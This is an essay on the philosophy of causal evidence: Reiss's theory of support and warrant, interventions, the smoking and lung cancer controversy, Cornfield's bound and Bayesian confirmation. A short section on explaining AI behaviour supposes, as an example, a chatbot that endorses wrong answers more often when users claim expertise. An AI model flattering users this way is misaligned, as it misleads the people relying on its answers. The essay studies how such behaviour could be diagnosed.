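# Correlations and Invariances as Evidence for Causal Hypotheses, and the Explanation of AI Behaviour

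## Causal hypotheses, patterns in data and what counts as evidence

A causal hypothesis is a claim that one variable brings about changes in another, for example that smoking causes lung cancer or that growth in the money supply causes prices to rise. Researchers usually cannot observe such a relation directly, so they look for patterns in recorded data, such as a correlation between the two variables or a change in one after somebody has altered the other, and treat these as evidence. Philosophers of science have long asked why such patterns should count as evidence, and how strong that evidence is when other explanations would predict the same patterns. Most of the worked examples come from medicine and economics. Researchers who try to explain the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same question, because they too have to infer why a system did something from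 records of what it did.

In *A Pragmatist Theory of Evidence*, Julian Reiss (2015) writes causal hypotheses as "I causes D", where I is the independent variable and D the dependent variable. He avoids C and E, for cause and effect, because the causal relation is only hypothesized at the start of an inquiry.

### Claims about types and claims about single events

"Aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans" is a type-level claim, which links a kind of exposure (aflatoxin is a poison that certain moulds produce) to a kind of disease in a population. "Wei's exposure to aflatoxin caused his liver cancer" is a claim about one event. Reiss (2014), in *What's Wrong With Our Theories of Evidence?*, gives several reasons why a type-level claim is not simply the sum of claims about single events. The claim about aflatoxin cannot mean that exposure gives everyone cancer, since only a minority of exposed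 people develop it. It also cannot mean only that exposure has given somebody cancer. Some people have died in car accidents because they wore a seat belt, but seat belts still save lives. A type-level claim can even be true without a single instance, such as "eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death", an example Reiss takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock.

In practice, investigators often rely on general causal claims to establish particular ones. Most methods for finding the cause of a single event, in history or in a court case, draw on knowledge of what causes of that kind do in a population. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether aflatoxin caused Wei's cancer should first know whether aflatoxin causes cancer in general.

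### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Philosophers have proposed many theories of what causation is. Reiss thinks that most of them mistake the evidence for causation for causation itself, but he finds them useful as a list of what to look for. If I causes D, we may expect:

- a correlation between I and D;
- a change in D after an intervention on I;
- I to be a necessary or sufficient condition for D, or an indispensable part of some sufficient condition;
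- a continuous process leading from I to D;
- a mechanism, meaning parts and activities through which I produces D.

Anyone with the data can check for a correlation fairly easily. A mechanism takes more work, because a researcher has to assemble it from smaller hypotheses about its parts, each with its own expected patterns. The list also reflects what people have learned about causes. A century ago most scientists tied causality to determinism, and a single case where the supposed cause occurred without its effect could rule the cause out. Scientists now mostly expect a correlation at best.

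A correlation is a statistical association between two variables, so knowing the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. Statisticians have several coefficients for measuring correlation, but Reiss knows of no generally accepted definition of correlation itself. Two time series whose averages drift over the years can have a nonzero Pearson coefficient (the most common measure) with no causal connection between them. Reiss and the economist Kevin Hoover agree on the numbers in such cases, but Reiss holds that the series are correlated and Hoover denies it.

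Correlations can also come from how researchers gather data. Suppose that conditions I and D are unrelated in the population, but a researcher's file includes only people with at least one of them. Anyone in the file without I must have D, so the two conditions are correlated in the file but not in the population. This effect, called Berkson's paradox, can occur in hospital records.

The best-known trouble is the confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. Low air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings storms, so barometer readings and storms go together. Seeing a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand is not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* applies to cases of this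 kind. Write X for the reading and Y for the storm. Then

P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

The left-hand statement is about observing a value, and the right-hand one is about setting it. Setting the needle stops it from depending on the air pressure, so the correlation disappears.

Setting a value in this way is an intervention. On Woodward and Hitchcock's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention on X for the purpose of learning about Y must meet four conditions. It must (1) take over control of X completely from X's usual causes, (2) not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, (3) not result from anything that affects Y by such a route, and (4) leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y. Each condition rules out a way of being misled. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle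 to match, her settings will predict storms very well, but they violate the third condition because air pressure affects storms independently of the needle. Patients who swallow a useless drug may recover because they expect to, which violates the second condition because giving the drug affected the outcome without involving the drug's chemistry. A natural event can count as an intervention if it meets all four conditions, and a free and deliberate act does not count if it fails any of them.

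How much hangs on interventions shows in a small piece of algebra from the same entry. Let U and V stand for influences that nobody has measured, and suppose that

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V.

Here X affects Y, and both affect Z. Now put the expression for Y into the equation for Z:

Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V).

If we read this new equation as a causal claim, Y has no influence on Z. Yet pairing the equation for Y with either equation for Z gives the same correlations among X, Y and Z. The two pairs differ only in what they imply would happen if somebody changed Y from outside.

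### Two uses of "invariance"

Writers in this literature use the word "invariance" for two different things. *A Theory of Evidence for Causal Claims*, a conference abstract with nearly the same list of indicators as Reiss's, uses it as the label for a change in the effect after an intervention on the cause. The word fits because the relation between the variables stays the same during the intervention, and the effect changes as a result.

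Woodward, whose work did most to put invariance at the centre of the debate, means something wider by it. In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* he starts from a minimal condition for X to cause Y, namely that some interventions on X go with a change in Y. A relation either meets this condition or doesn't, but relations that meet it can differ in their invariance, which is the extent to which they would continue to hold as other things change. His example, borrowed from David Lewis, is a shot through the heart at close range, which would have killed the victim in almost any weather and whatever the victim's income. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building also causes it to land on a particular spot in the street, but a slightly different wind would have put it somewhere else. Both relations are causal, but we could rely only on the first in other circumstances. Woodward (2009),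 in *Causation in Biology*, calls this persistence under changed background conditions "stability".

A relation can hold firmly in one society but not in another. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Joshua Knobe discusses a woman called Samantha whose genes are connected with whether she can read only because her society is racist. Without the racism, the connection would disappear. An experiment carried out entirely within that society would not reveal this dependence.

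It is therefore safest to use "change under intervention" for the single finding that D changed when somebody altered I, and to keep "invariance" for the stability of the relation across interventions and settings. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Nancy Cartwright criticises writers for treating the senses of invariance as interchangeable, and proves that the distinction matters for a restricted class of systems (deterministic ones with linear equations). One kind of test replaces the law that normally fixes a variable with an arbitrary setting, as when somebody moves a barometer needle by hand. An equation is causally correct exactly when it stays true under all such settings of its independent variables. Another kind of test only compares different situations under the same causal laws. Every true equation passes this test, including equations that link two effects of a common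 cause, so passing it proves nothing about causation. For tests within one system, Cartwright asks whether the equation correctly predicts how much the effect changes, which she does not think should still be called invariance.

### From pattern to hypothesis and back

We can infer a causal hypothesis from a pattern in data, or a pattern from a causal hypothesis, but a strong inference in one direction does not guarantee a strong inference in the other. For example, a correlation between smoking and lung cancer may be evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. If we already accept that smoking causes lung cancer, we may have grounds to expect a correlation in a country where nobody has yet collected the figures.

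Reiss's hypothetical example of a medical test illustrates the gap. One person in a thousand has a disease, and the test is positive for everyone who has it, but also for 5% of healthy people. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy ones. The chance that a person with a positive result is ill is therefore 100 in 5,095, or about 2%. Many people answer 95%, because they mistake the test's error rate among the healthy for the chance that a positive result is wrong.

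It is easy to confuse whether a correlation is evidence for a causal hypothesis with whether the hypothesis lets us predict the correlation, and the usual way of explaining evidence adds to the confusion. On Reiss's account, roughly, a correlation supports a causal hypothesis because we would be entitled to expect it if the hypothesis were true. The definition of evidence therefore includes an expectation derived from the hypothesis. But to derive it we only have to suppose that the hypothesis is true. A detective can suppose that the butler did it, and conclude that she should look for his fingerprints on the knife, without believing he is guilty. To actually predict a correlation, we would need some confidence in the hypothesis, and even then, as Reiss puts it, accepting the hypothesis only lets us infer that the variables will "probably/likely/possibly" be correlated.

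Talk of explanation can blur the difference further. The philosopher Peter Achinstein holds that something is evidence for a hypothesis only if an explanatory connection between the two is more likely than not. The hypothesis may explain the evidence, the evidence may explain the hypothesis, or something else may explain both. On this view, a well-established causal relation could be evidence that a correlation exists. Reiss points out that inference and explanation often don't go together. A falling barometer, for example, lets us infer that a storm is coming but doesn't explain the storm.

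### Support and warrant

The patient's positive test counts in favour of the disease because it raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%, but it is still a poor reason to conclude that he is ill. Ordinary English uses "evidence" for both a sign that counts in favour of a hypothesis and a body of facts that entitles us to infer it. Reiss calls the sign "support" and the entitlement "warrant".

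Reiss uses a television scene to distinguish collecting facts from making up one's mind. A detective asks somebody who knew the victim for an alibi, and the person protests at being thought a murderer. The detective replies that she believes nothing and only collects facts. If the person has no alibi, that supports the hypothesis that he did it, or at least, as Reiss hedges, it is relevant and does not count against the hypothesis. Plenty of innocent people have no alibi either, so nobody should draw a conclusion yet.

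In Reiss's view, a hypothesis needs support to be warranted, but it can have a great deal of support and still have no warrant. If a suspect's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, but there is an innocent explanation for them and his alibi is unshakeable, the fingerprints still support the hypothesis that he is guilty, even though it has no warrant. Similarly, a cough supports a diagnosis of lung cancer, as well as countless other diagnoses, and still does after other tests have excluded cancer.

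Reiss illustrates warrant with a correlation from a well-designed randomised trial, in which the treatment and control groups are known to be balanced and measurement and coding are done with great care. The correlation alone is support, and it becomes warrant when combined with everything known about how the trial produced it. Warrant comes in degrees, though Reiss does not assume that the degrees are probabilities. We may be able to rank one hypothesis above another without having a sensible way to say by how much.

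Achinstein thinks a separate notion of support is unnecessary. He takes evidence to be a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and a good reason must meet a threshold. Raising a hypothesis's probability slightly does not give us a good reason to believe it, just as adding one person to a small group does not make it a crowd. Reiss agrees that a slight increase is not enough, but replies that researchers also need to know which facts bear on a hypothesis before anyone can judge it, and that a theory that covers only good reasons to believe does not tell them. His reply seems right, at least for anyone planning an investigation, who has to decide what data to collect before the hypothesis can be judged.

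Reiss distinguishes direct support, which bears on the hypothesis itself, from indirect support, which counts against a rival hypothesis. Lawyers and medical researchers use "direct" differently. Lawyers call evidence direct when it would prove a fact without further inference, as an eyewitness's testimony to a killing would. Fingerprints on the weapon are direct support in Reiss's sense but circumstantial evidence in court. Medical researchers who compare treatments call evidence direct when a trial has compared the two treatments with each other, and indirect when trials have compared each of them only with a third, such as a placebo.

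### Patterns in the behaviour of AI systems

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers so that the model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before. A chatbot is usually a language model trained further to answer users. Programmers do not write the rules by which it replies, so its developers can see every number in the model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

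Researchers look for the reasons for a model's behaviour in two ways. In a behavioural evaluation, they give the model chosen inputs and compare its responses without looking inside. In an interpretability study, they examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Sometimes they only record activations and check which ones correlate with which behaviour. In other studies, they change activations partway through the computation and measure the effect on the output. The difference between observing a value and setting it therefore applies inside the model as well as outside it. Editing a prompt or an activation is an intervention in the strict sense only if it meets the same conditions as moving the barometer needle by hand.

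Suppose a chatbot endorses wrong answers more often when the user claims to be an expert. The claim may be the cause, or the cause may be something that tends to come with it, such as harder questions or a more confident tone.

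## The view that an expected pattern is direct support

If a user's claim to be an expert causes the chatbot to endorse wrong answers, we should find that it endorses them more often when users make that claim. Hypothetico-deductivism, which the philosophers A. J. Ayer and Carl Hempel defended, is one long-standing explanation of why that finding would count as evidence. It holds that a statement supports a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis entails it, usually with the help of background knowledge. On this view, scientists test a hypothesis by deducing something from it and checking whether it is true.

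Most philosophers have given up this theory, which Clark Glymour called "hopeless" in 1980. But many biomedical and social scientists still reason this way, as Huang (2019) notes in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, a doctoral thesis that Reiss helped to supervise. Reiss thinks the scientists are largely right to ask what they should find if the hypothesis were true and then look for it. He thinks the philosophers went wrong by insisting that the expectation must follow deductively from the hypothesis.

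### From entailment to expectation

Fifty heads in fifty tosses is good support for the hypothesis that a coin is biased, but the hypothesis does not entail that series of tosses or any other. Reiss argues that the same is true of causal hypotheses. "Smoking causes lung cancer" does not entail that the two will be correlated in a given set of records, because a cause can act along two paths whose effects cancel out. It also does not entail that an intervention on smoking will change the rate of lung cancer. Economists have been wary of assuming such changes since Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt to a new policy, so a relation that held before the policy may not hold after it. Yet scientists routinely treat both correlations and changes under intervention as support for causal hypotheses.

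Reiss argues that defenders of the old theory could never add enough background assumptions to make the correlation follow from the causal hypothesis, because a true hypothesis can fail to produce a correlation for indefinitely many reasons. Huang adds that working scientists need not accept assumptions introduced just to make the deduction work.

Entailment is also too weak a requirement for evidence. Every statement entails itself, but no scientist would offer a hypothesis as evidence for itself. "Aflatoxin causes liver cancer" entails that aflatoxin exists, and Reiss says that no biomedical scientist would regard the poison's existence as a sign that it causes cancer.

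Reiss's repair replaces entailment with expectation. Something supports a hypothesis if and only if it is a pattern in the data that we are entitled to expect on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. Murderers often leave fingerprints on their weapons, so a suspect's prints on the knife support the hypothesis that he did it. He may still be guilty if there are no prints, since he may have worn gloves or wiped the handle, or, in one of Reiss's examples, a cat may have licked the prints off. The definition refers to a pattern because a hypothesis rarely leads us to expect particular data. If a coin is biased towards heads, we may expect more heads than tails, but we have no reason to expect exactly 17 heads in 20 tosses.

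What we are entitled to expect depends on what we know about the world. Fingerprints identify people only because the ridges on our fingers vary so much, and investigators could not use them until the late nineteenth century, when somebody worked out how to compare them. Reiss concludes that whether something is evidence depends partly on what people know at the time. On this view, a fingerprint on a knife handle would not have been evidence in 1750.

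For causal hypotheses, general background knowledge supplies the five expected patterns already listed. Researchers have to infer two of them, the continuous process and the mechanism, step by step. Suppose somebody proposes that smoke leaves a residue in the lungs and that the residue damages lung cells. A table of deaths can't show either step. The first step leads us to expect residue in smokers' lungs, and the second leads us to expect damage in cells exposed to it. Each step also has rival hypotheses. For example, the residue might come from city air. A researcher must find these patterns and deal with the rivals before she can join the steps and use the mechanism as support for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer.

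Reiss leaves one familiar item off the list: claims about what would have happened to D if I had been different. He accepts that such claims can support a causal hypothesis, but thinks we need a good deal of causal knowledge before we can establish them.

### Rival hypotheses and indirect support

We would expect I and D to be correlated if I causes D, but also if D causes I, if a confounder causes both, or if the researcher's records include only people who have some common effect of the two. Direct support therefore cannot distinguish the hypothesis from these rivals. To distinguish them, Reiss relies on indirect support, a pattern in the data that is incompatible with what a rival would lead us to expect. For example, a second suspect's alibi indirectly supports the hypothesis that the first suspect is guilty.

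A rival in this sense is another explanation of the evidence, and it doesn't have to involve a different culprit. If the first suspect found the body by chance and picked up the knife, that would also explain his fingerprints.

Evidence that gives indirect support also has rival explanations. The detective infers the second suspect's alibi from the suspect's own statement, a friend's confirmation, a petrol receipt and a credit card record. But a guilty suspect would also claim to have been at a restaurant, the friend may be lying, the receipt may belong to somebody else, and the card record may be fake. Reiss therefore extends his definition so that a pattern also counts as indirect support if it conflicts with a rival explanation of an earlier piece of indirect support. CCTV footage of the second suspect at the restaurant would count, because it conflicts with the explanation that the friend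 lied.

The extended definition isn't circular, even though it uses indirect support to define indirect support, because the lowest layer refers only to direct support and each later layer refers to the one below. But it leads to a regress. A study may show that no confounder could have produced a correlation, but that study may be biased, and so may any check on it. Researchers could never accept anything if they had to rule out every such possibility.

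Part of the answer is that Reiss requires an empirical reason for taking a rival seriously, so a scientist may ignore the possibility that an evil demon arranged the data. Some reasons apply to a whole type of study. For example, selection bias is always a relevant rival when researchers observe people without assigning them to groups. Other reasons are specific to the case. Reiss calls a rival "salient" when it has direct support of its own.

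### Smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s

Researchers noticed that cigarette consumption and lung cancer were rising together, and began to investigate the connection in the 1930s. Most of the early direct support came from studies that compared the past smoking of people who already had lung cancer with that of other people. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill instead sent questionnaires about smoking to 40,000 British doctors, then recorded who died and of what. By 1956 they had reported that smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by about 24. According to figures Reiss gives from the end of the decade, moderate smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, and people who smoked more than two packs a day had at least 60 times the risk.

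Many scientists were not persuaded that smoking caused disease. Rothstein, a historian of the controversy, describes biomedical scientists and physicians committed to laboratory work who refused to accept statistical correlations as compelling evidence for this. Critics also proposed specific rival hypotheses, and the success of Reiss's account depends on how well it describes what happened to those hypotheses.

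The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that a genetic factor disposes some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He had direct support for the first half of this claim, because identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins, even when separated at birth. The psychologist Hans Eysenck and colleagues added that people smoke more the more extraverted they are, and that extraversion is partly inherited. Scientists already knew that genes affect susceptibility to cancer. Fisher's hypothesis was therefore salient in Reiss's sense.

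Several findings counted against the genetic explanation. People who quit smoking had a much lower risk of lung cancer than people who continued, although quitting does not change a person's genes. Lung cancer became more common among men decades before it did among women, and in the United States before Canada, following the spread of smoking in each group. The gene would have had to mutate in one sex first and in the other a few decades later to produce this pattern. Pipe and cigar smoking were associated with cancers of the mouth and larynx but not of the lung, which is hard to explain by a general disposition to smoke and to get lung cancer.

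None of this strictly refutes Fisher. His defenders could have said that people who manage to quit carry a weaker form of the gene. But they would then have needed another explanation for the difference between men and women, and another for Canada. The hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer leads us to expect all of these patterns without extra assumptions.

Joseph Berkson, after whom the paradox about hospital records is named, had a different worry, that the researchers' choice of subjects could have produced the correlation. Many of the early studies drew their subjects from hospitals, and this could have happened if the patients used for comparison did not have the smoking habits of the general population. Doll and Hill's survey of doctors was evidence against this explanation, because the doctors were not recruited as hospital patients and the smokers among them still died of lung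 cancer far more often than the non-smokers.

A third possibility was that lung cancer had not become more common, and that physicians had been recording deaths from other diseases, such as tuberculosis, as lung cancer. An error of only 11% in the diagnosis of tuberculosis could have accounted for the entire recorded increase. Alexander Gilliam tested this idea in 1955 by arranging the mortality figures by age and sex, using no statistics beyond simple averages. If the true rate of lung cancer had stayed constant, the error in diagnosis would have had to be 3% among people aged 35 to 44 and 59% among people aged 75 or over, and to differ between men and women. Physicians may well make more mistakes with older patients, but an error rate almost twenty times as high is very hard to believe.

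### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Fisher did not say which gene he had in mind, so nobody could test his hypothesis by looking for that gene. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues found a way to constrain it anyway. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and smoking has no effect on that risk, any single hidden factor that explains the whole difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

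The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that people either have the factor or lack it. Let p be the share of smokers who have it and q the share of non-smokers who have it, with p larger than q. Let r be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and s the lower risk for people without it. Since smoking by assumption makes no difference, these risks are the same for smokers and non-smokers. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

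R = [s + p(r − s)] / [s + q(r − s)].

Multiplying the denominator of R by p/q gives (p/q)s + p(r − s), which is at least as large as the numerator because p/q is greater than 1. So R is at most p/q, and it equals p/q only when s is zero, meaning that nobody without the factor gets the disease.

If 5% of non-smokers carried Fisher's gene, at least 45% of smokers would have to carry it. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, the gene could not account for all of smokers' extra risk, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. Usually the gene would have to be far more common among smokers than this minimum. For example, if half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers had a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, the gene would be five times as common among smokers, but their risk would be only about 2.9 times as high.

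The same equation gives a second limit. Smokers' risk cannot exceed r and non-smokers' risk cannot fall below s, so R cannot exceed r/s either. The hidden factor must itself multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. This explains why Reiss puts so much weight on the size of the effect. He reports that a study of lung cancer and blood groups, which people inherit, found a difference of only 27%. If that means a 27% higher risk, a factor of this strength could never make smokers' risk more than 1.27 times that of non-smokers. (Reiss later describes the 27% as the share of cancer susceptibility that genetic factors can account for, which is a different quantity.)

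Cornfield's bound shows how common among smokers and how dangerous Fisher's gene would have to be to explain the ninefold ratio. It does not rule the gene out, and judging whether such a gene is credible requires medical knowledge. The bound also takes the ratio as given, so it does not address misdiagnosis or the problem Berkson raised, either of which could have made the ratio wrong.

### Grades of warrant and when to stop

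Reiss argues that a hypothesis has warrant to the extent that it has direct support and researchers have eliminated its rivals. He defines four grades of warrant, all of which require direct support.

| Grade | Rivals that the indirect support eliminates |
|---|---|
| Proof | All relevant rivals |
| Strong warrant | All salient rivals and some that are not salient |
| Moderate warrant | Most rivals, including some salient ones |
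| Weak warrant | Some rivals |

Eliminating a salient rival counts for more because a true hypothesis is more likely than a false one to leave traces in the data. In the version that Huang quotes, weak warrant means that none of the eliminated rivals is salient. Reiss admits that the choice of three grades below proof is arbitrary, but he thinks it matches practice at bodies such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

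"Proof" here is weaker than mathematical proof, since researchers may have overlooked a rival hypothesis or rejected one by mistake. Reiss points out that Doll was already using the word about smoking in 1953. Judging by Reiss's own table, Doll seems to have used it too early, since neither the first results of the survey of doctors nor Gilliam's analysis of diagnostic error had appeared.

Researchers still have to decide when to stop checking the evidence against each rival. They often do so by trusting their colleagues. Reiss makes this trust the default, so scientists may rely on each other's claims unless somebody has a specific reason to doubt them. But he thinks it would be naive to leave everything to trust, given the scandals in drug research and the statistical reasons for thinking that many published findings are false. He offers four guidelines for cases where there is a reason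 for doubt.

The first is the size of the effect. A larger effect needs less probing because it is harder to explain with a rival hypothesis. Huang illustrates this with parachutes, which nobody has had to test in a randomised trial. People who jump without one may differ from other jumpers, for instance in their mental health. But suppose that 1 person in 10,000 survives a jump without a parachute and 9,900 in 10,000 survive with one. The odds of survival are then almost a million times better with a parachute, and no difference between the two groups could account for that. Reiss notes, however, that a large effect doesn't rule out fraud, since someone who invents data can invent a large effect.

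Another guideline is to look at how and when the effect appears. If smoking causes lung cancer, we expect heavier smokers to have a higher risk, the disease to appear some years after people take up smoking, and the risk to fall when they stop. A rival hypothesis may explain the overall correlation but not these details. Reiss also asks how many assumptions lie between the data and the result. Gilliam's averages needed very few, whereas a complicated statistical model may need many doubtful ones. Finally, further checking takes time and money and sometimes leads to deaths, so researchers should weigh these drawbacks against the chance of correcting a mistake.

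Reiss believes that such rules settled the smoking controversy fairly quickly, since much of the medical profession was convinced by the mid-1950s. But they are rules of thumb, and two competent researchers could apply all of them and stop at different points.

### Trivial consequences

Reiss may not escape his own objections to hypothetico-deductivism. If a hypothesis entails something, we are surely entitled to expect it if we suppose that the hypothesis is true. For example, if we suppose that aflatoxin causes liver cancer, we may expect aflatoxin to exist. Huang makes the same point with an invented "Lepler's first law", according to which the planets travel around the sun in square orbits. The law leads us to expect that there is a sun, so the existence of the sun seems to be direct support for square orbits.

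Huang proposes to add a condition of relevance. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the supposed evidence and C for the context, including what we already know. E is irrelevant to H if

P(E | H and C) = P(E | C),

so that E is just as likely whether or not we suppose H. We already know that there is a sun, and every rival law of planetary motion says so too, so the sun's existence is irrelevant to Lepler's law. Even if Reiss let it count as direct support, it would eliminate no rivals and so would add nothing to the law's warrant.

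Under this condition, whether an existence claim counts as support depends on what people already know, and Huang accepts that consequence. Before the early 1980s, most people thought that stress and spicy food caused stomach ulcers. Then researchers identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. On Huang's view, its existence did support the hypothesis that it causes ulcers, although most of the support came from other findings. People with the bacterium were more likely to have ulcers, patients recovered when they took antibiotics, and researchers discovered that the bacterium survives in the stomach by neutralising the acid with ammonia. Huang's condition therefore gives the result Reiss wants for the sun and for aflatoxin as we know it today, but it does not fully fit his remark that biomedical scientists would never treat a cause's existence as support, because they might do so for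 a newly discovered substance.

The objection about self-support is harder to answer. Reiss says that no self-respecting scientist would take the truth of a hypothesis as support for itself, but Huang points out that a hypothetico-deductivist could say the same. Requiring evidence to be a pattern in the data does not help either, because some hypotheses just describe a pattern, such as the hypothesis that a series of tosses contained far more heads than tails. Huang's preferred answer is that we look for evidence to establish what we do not yet know, and we would already have to know a hypothesis to use it as evidence for itself. This answer fits Reiss's theory, which already makes evidence depend on context, better than it fits a theory that defines evidence by logic alone.

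Reiss's definition of indirect support also needs refining. It requires a pattern incompatible with what a rival hypothesis leads us to expect, but few of the findings about smoking were logically incompatible with any rival. It was logically possible, for example, that misdiagnosis was twenty times as common among the old. Huang therefore reads "incompatible" as "unlikely enough, if the rival were true". Findings that conflict with a rival also differ from findings that the rival merely fails to explain. K's being the murderer would explain neither his alibi nor his having human DNA, but only the alibi counts against his guilt.

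### Rivals nobody has thought of

A hypothesis counts as proved on Reiss's scale when researchers have eliminated every relevant rival. But the true explanation may be one that nobody has proposed, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this is a serious problem for science in general. Reiss accepts that, on his theory, a proved hypothesis may be false. If nobody has thought of another plausible rival, then no further rival is relevant in that context, and the hypothesis is proved. Later findings or new ideas may overturn the proof. Reiss thinks this is harmless as long as everybody understands that proof is fallible.

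A grade of warrant should measure how far we can rely on a hypothesis, but this grade depends partly on how hard people have tried to find rivals. A hypothesis that has faced critics as able as Fisher and Berkson may get the same grade as one that nobody has questioned. If a rival is relevant only once somebody has proposed a plausible account of it, then a bacterial cause was not a relevant rival to the stress theory of ulcers before the 1980s, so researchers could have eliminated every relevant rival and called the stress theory proved.

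Researchers can sometimes eliminate a whole class of rivals without naming them, as Cornfield's bound allows for hidden common causes. The bound applies to hormones and personality traits as much as to genes, including any that nobody had discovered in 1959. Reiss could reply that no method can take account of an idea that nobody has had, but this example shows that the reply is too pessimistic. The four grades do not record whether researchers have ruled out rivals one at a time or as a class, so it would help to report this alongside the grade.

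### Values and the rejection of rivals

A conflicting pattern never proves a rival hypothesis wrong, so someone has to decide when to reject it. Reiss holds that values do and should influence this decision. If little depends on it, researchers can keep considering a rival despite dramatic evidence against it. But if the decision is likely to have large effects on people's welfare, as with smoking, he says the standard for rejecting a rival should be lower.

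That rule is too simple. Large effects on welfare can also be a reason for caution, for instance if rejecting the rival would lead a government to withdraw a useful medicine. The important question is which mistake would be worse, as Reiss's own account of the smoking case shows. A consensus that cigarettes are dangerous does some harm even if it is mistaken, because smokers lose a pleasure or worry about their health, and tobacco companies and growers lose money. It benefits public health only if the hypothesis is true. Most cancer researchers in the 1950s thought that the uncertain benefit outweighed the harm, and Reiss believes that without this agreement about values they would have found it much harder to agree about the facts.

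People with different values could reach a different conclusion. According to Rothstein, the cigarette industry took up the views of the scientists who demanded laboratory evidence. In 1981 the chairman of R. J. Reynolds still objected that the campaign against tobacco rested on statistical inferences unsupported by clinical findings. Reiss grants that continuing to believe in Fisher's gene would not necessarily have been irrational, and that people with different values will judge the drawbacks and benefits of further inquiry differently. It seems to follow that the same evidence could warrant a hypothesis strongly for a health ministry and only weakly for a tobacco company.

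One way to avoid this is for scientists to report only how well each rival fits the data. The ministry could then decide that the risk justifies a warning, even if Fisher's hypothesis has not been ruled out. Reiss denies that the two decisions can be separated so neatly. He quotes an example from Nancy Cartwright, in which a supervisor must decide whether to endorse a scientific claim to a student who may join a research group that depends on it. The supervisor should consider the student's prospects together with the evidence.

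The example shows that the consequences matter to what the supervisor should tell the student, but not that the evidence for the claim gets weaker because the student's career is at stake. Reiss is more convincing when he says that researchers must stop inquiring at some point and that choosing when involves trade-offs. Anyone who reports that a rival hypothesis has been eliminated has made such a choice, and readers who weigh the trade-offs differently need to know what it was.

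### Counting and ranking rivals

Reiss says that the strength of a warrant depends on the number of rivals eliminated, but there is no obvious way to count them. "A gene causes both smoking and lung cancer" could count as one rival or as one for each gene. Reiss also says that the list of non-causal reasons for a correlation is open-ended, and nobody can eliminate "most" of an open-ended list. His requirement of an empirical reason shortens the list, and salience gives the important rivals more weight. Even so, his grades of warrant work best as a rough summary of an argument already made. Gilliam's age groups explain more about why the smoking hypothesis was accepted than the number of rivals does.

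The grades also treat elimination as all or nothing, although Reiss considers it a matter of judgement. An absent fingerprint does not clear a suspect, because the expectation of finding one was loose. The expectations we derive from rival hypotheses are often just as loose, so some rivals will conflict with the data badly and others only a little, a difference the grades do not capture.

Elimination can nonetheless do a lot without numbers. Huang discusses a hypothetical case in which large randomised trials of two drugs give identical positive results. One drug has a well-understood mechanism, and the other is a homeopathic remedy. If the remedy works, we expect it to work through some mechanism, but chemistry and biology make any such mechanism implausible. This counts against the remedy but not against the other drug. The same objection doesn't apply to general anaesthetics, because their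 mechanism is not fully understood but is not implausible.

The theory works less well when several hypotheses remain. Suppose somebody draws an ace from a standard pack. It may be the ace of spades or one of the other three aces. We would expect to see an ace on either hypothesis, and nothing eliminates either, so on Reiss's account they are equally well supported. But the second is three times as probable, and Huang thinks a theory of evidence should be able to reflect this difference.

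Huang's medical example is closer than the pack of cards to the causal hypotheses that Reiss set out to explain, although it concerns the diagnosis of one patient. A doctor sees a patient whose symptoms fit several common neurological disorders and also myasthenia gravis, which affects about 15 people in 100,000 in the United Kingdom. None of the findings conflicts with myasthenia gravis, but the doctor sensibly sets it aside for now. Reiss could say that the context justifies this, since tests for such an unlikely disease would cost more than they are worth. Huang accepts that this answer gives the right result but finds it opaque, because the tests are poor value precisely when the disease is improbable.

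## The view that evidence is a change in probability

An account of evidence that uses probabilities has no difficulty with the rare disease or the pack of cards. Bayesians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, give each hypothesis a probability before they consider a finding (the prior) and another in the light of it (the posterior). On their criterion, E is evidence for H if and only if

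P(H | E) > P(H).

If the finding lowers the probability of H, it is evidence against H, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, it is irrelevant. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. In the example of the ace drawn from a pack, the hypotheses "the ace of spades" and "one of the other three aces" both have a likelihood of 1, so their posteriors, 1/4 and 3/4, are in the same ratio as their priors.

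Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, treats each assignment of probabilities as representing background knowledge and a view of what is relevant to what. These probabilities need not be anybody's actual beliefs. A finding supports a hypothesis only relative to an assignment of probabilities.

### Support in both directions

The Bayesian criterion is symmetric. As long as neither probability is zero,

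P(H | E) > P(H) exactly when P(H and E) > P(H) × P(E),

and P(H and E) > P(H) × P(E) exactly when P(E | H) > P(E).

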